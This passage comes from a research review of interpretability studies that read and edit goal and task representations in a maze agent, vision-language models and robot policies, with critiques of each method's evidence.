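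The success of replacing activations at all layers provides little evidence of a goal representation. The rest of the network can access the grid only through the activations at the grid's tokens, so replacing all of them is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt. Similarly, replacing the last token's activations at every layer replaces the computation that produces the answer.

The failures when patching one layer don't show that the model doesn't use the decoded map either. By the time the patched layer runs, later tokens may already have copied what they need from the grid, and the patch can't undo this. If the written reasoning already names a move, the model can also get the answer from that text. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over several layers, which fits the results, but they didn't find a smaller set of layers that would be enough.

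### Moving the cheese

Editing had worked better in 2023 on a much smaller network. Mini and colleagues studied a maze-solving agent trained with cheese in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

After finding the eleven channels that tracked the cheese, they chose one of the 32,768 activations at that point in the network, in a position corresponding to another part of the maze, and set it to a high value. The agent often went there instead. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves leading to it. In 13 × 13 mazes, the result averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven.

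An agent that chose the right move with probability 0.647 at every step would complete a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time. Real cheese also attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did, so the researchers had not found everything in the network that tracks the cheese. The edits worked best for squares near the usual route to the top right corner.

Another edit used the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top right corner worked when added but not when subtracted. If the vectors simply controlled how strongly the agent pursued each goal, adding and subtracting should both have worked.

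The channels therefore represent where the cheese is, but the network doesn't always act on that information. A simple statistical model used the distances between the cheese, the corner and the point where the routes split to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. It was right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that the agent would.

### Vectors that carry a task

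The cheese channels represent a place, but researchers have also found vectors in language models that represent what to do with an input the model hasn't received yet. Hendel and colleagues (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) proposed that a model given examples such as "Greece: Athens" compresses them into a single vector for the task, in this case naming a country's capital. They called these task vectors and function vectors, respectively.

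Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether a vector made from text also works for images. They gave a vision-language model five text examples and saved one layer's activations at the token just before the last answer. They then gave the model only a picture, such as one representing a country, and inserted the saved vector at the matching position. An answer counted as correct if its first token was right. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

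| Model | Picture alone | With text examples in the prompt | With image examples in the prompt | With vector from text examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 0% | 18% | – | 32% |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 18% | 31% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 43% | 51% |

Always giving the most common answer from the examples would score 14%. The vector can't contain the answer, because the examples it comes from don't include the country in the picture, and merely disrupting the model wouldn't produce the right capital. The vector must therefore carry information about the task, although the model still gets about half or more of the answers wrong.

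The vector did better than the text examples it came from, even though the examples contain more information. With the examples in the prompt, the models often just described the picture. They had the task information but needed the patched-in vector to apply it.

Written instructions can produce task vectors too. In Idefics2, a vector from an instruction worked about as well as one from five examples. Luo and colleagues also used such vectors to override a question already in the prompt. For pairs of questions about the same image, the model attempted the new question 36% of the time with the vector, compared with 10% without it and 9% when the system prompt contained the new question. For creative tasks, such as inventing a book title, the vector raised the rate from 8% to 65%. Another language model judged only whether the answers attempted the new task, not whether they were correct.

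Luo and colleagues took Idefics2's activations at the token just before the answer and converted each layer's activations into the words they most resembled. When the task was to name a country's capital, about the first half of the layers gave the punctuation mark at that position, the next 40% gave words like "headquarters" and "cities", and the last 10% gave the name of a city. The network seems to represent the task first and combine it with the particular country later.

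### Giving a robot a missing instruction

Robot policies also have vectors of this kind. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, ran π0 on 20 demonstrations of each LIBERO task and averaged the activations at the instruction's words over all time steps. With a blank instruction, the policy completed 16% to 28% of tasks, depending on the suite. Adding the averaged activations raised the completion rate to between 81% and 94%.

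Li then combined two tasks. If π0 has learned to put the cream cheese in the bowl and to put the bowl on the cabinet, it may still fail to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Li's edit adds

(1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂)

to the activations, where T₁ and T₂ are the averages for the two known tasks and α rises from 0 to 1 during the episode. At first the edit favours the first task, halfway through it is zero, and by the end it favours the second. On 20 new combinations, success rose from 9% to 83%. The policy had the skills it needed, but a person had to choose the two tasks and decide how fast to switch between them.

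Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran a similar test with stronger controls. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited one layer's activations at the positions of the instruction's words. One edit replaced the activations with their average under the real instruction, and another added the difference between the averages for the real instruction and the filler. As controls, they instead added a random vector of the same size or the difference for another task. The table shows how often the robot completed the chosen task.

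| Policy | Filler only | Real instruction | Replaced activations | Added difference | Random vector | Another task's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 8% | 93% | 91% | 75% | 4% | 1% |
| SmolVLA | 0% | 92% | 88% | 52% | 0% | 1% |
| X-VLA | 2% | 96% | – | 56% | 3% | 0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3% | 91% | – | 93% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 20% | 100% | – | 27% | 20% | 0% |

In the first four policies, behaviour clearly depends on the content of the edit. Adding the same vector at every word position was enough for π0.5, but the edit for SmolVLA had to differ between positions. The edit hardly helped OpenVLA-OFT, which processes images and instructions in one network, without a separate vision-language pathway.

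These edits might restore little more than the instruction itself. In π0.5 they worked at layers 2 and 5, but an initial search at layers 9 and 13 found nothing. In layers this early, the activations at the instruction's positions may still mostly encode its words. Grant and colleagues note that they did not test the edit against a competing instruction. Because the scores count only the chosen task, they also don't show whether another task's difference made the robot do that task.

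One smaller experiment did insert goal information from a different task. In the last layer of the part of π0.5 that generates movements, a classifier based on three combinations of activations could tell four tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy. Grant and colleagues replaced the 20 dimensions, out of 1,024, that best distinguished the tasks with values from another task. The robot still completed its original task every time in three of five task pairs, and 67% of the time in a fourth. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the layer represents the goal and the movement separately. A simpler explanation is that the goal can be decoded from this layer, but the policy doesn't need those dimensions to choose its task. But replacing 15 dimensions linked to movement also did little harm, so the policy may just be insensitive to small edits.

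### Replaying recorded movements

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports a much larger edit. Grant and colleagues recorded the activity of the last two layers in the movement-generating part of π0.5 during one task. They then substituted it into the same layers, at every step, while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the robot's movements were closer in direction to those of the recorded task than to those of the new one. The robot completed the new task in only 2.6% of episodes.

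In 200 episodes, random vectors of the same size produced movements closer to the recorded task 45.5% of the time, about what chance would give. On a real robot arm, the recorded activations made the robot do the recorded task in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 with the two tasks reversed. Without them, it did the recorded task in none of 49 trials.

Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy contains movement programs tied to fixed positions in the workspace. As evidence, they report that when they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. But the edit would produce this result whatever the policy had learned, because it essentially plays back recorded movements. It replaces the last layers before the output, at every position from which the network generates actions, so nothing in the current image can affect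 the movement. Grant and colleagues themselves found that the output matches the recorded action exactly if the random noise from which the policy builds each action is also the same.

When they gave the real robot the task's ordinary instruction without changing its activations, it reached for the object in its new position. This is evidence against a goal tied to fixed coordinates, at least for this robot and these tasks. Other evidence supports such a goal. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects cut π0.5's success rate from over 90% to between 8% and 38%, and Li found that policies often go to where the named object was during training.

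In a weaker version of the edit, Grant and colleagues mixed recorded and current activations at two successive layers. With a quarter of the recorded signal at each layer, the robot followed the recorded task in 4 of 35 episodes, and its success at the instructed task fell from 34 to 19 of 35. With half, it followed the recorded task in 34 of 35. Because they mixed the signals twice, even the half-strength edit left the current scene with less than half of the influence.

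The results for other policies depend heavily on the measure. For X-VLA, the rate was 99.8% excluding moments when the movement resembled both tasks about equally, and 39.5% including them. For GR00T N1.5, it was 57.0% when the researchers compared the policy's actions and 6.7% when they compared the gripper's speed and direction.

### Which representations depend on the current observation

Most representations that researchers have read or edited either depend on the instruction alone or the current observation alone, or have been tested for dependence on only one of them.

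| Representation | Depends on the current observation | Depends on the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded map in GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | Not tested, since the target is always G |
| Latent plan in Somniloquy | Yes | No instruction given |
| Cheese channels in the maze network | Yes | No instruction given |
| Task vectors for image questions | No | Yes |
| Edits at a robot's instruction words | No, the edit stays fixed during the episode | Yes |
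| Last movement layers of π0.5 | Yes | Yes |

Task vectors encode the task alone, because the model computes them before it receives the picture. It is less clear what the robot edits encode. Averaging removes whatever changes from moment to moment, but it can preserve the usual scene shown in a task's recordings. An edit labelled "cream cheese" could therefore encode the object's name or the place where the cream cheese normally stands. Li found that policies return to an object's old position, so the second possibility is hard to dismiss.

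The last movement layers of π0.5 depend on both inputs, but their contents are close to the movement itself. If π0.5 forms a latent goal, that goal is more likely to lie between the early layers, where the instruction's words can be restored, and these last layers.

Researchers could look for a goal representation by adapting the patching test with the red and green squares. They would record activations while the robot follows an instruction, move the named object, and then insert a single recorded snapshot at one layer at a time. Moving the robot's arm as well would help show whether the snapshot stores a place or a movement. The robot would go from its new starting point to the object's old position if the snapshot stores a place, but would repeat the recorded motion and end up somewhere else if it stores a movement.
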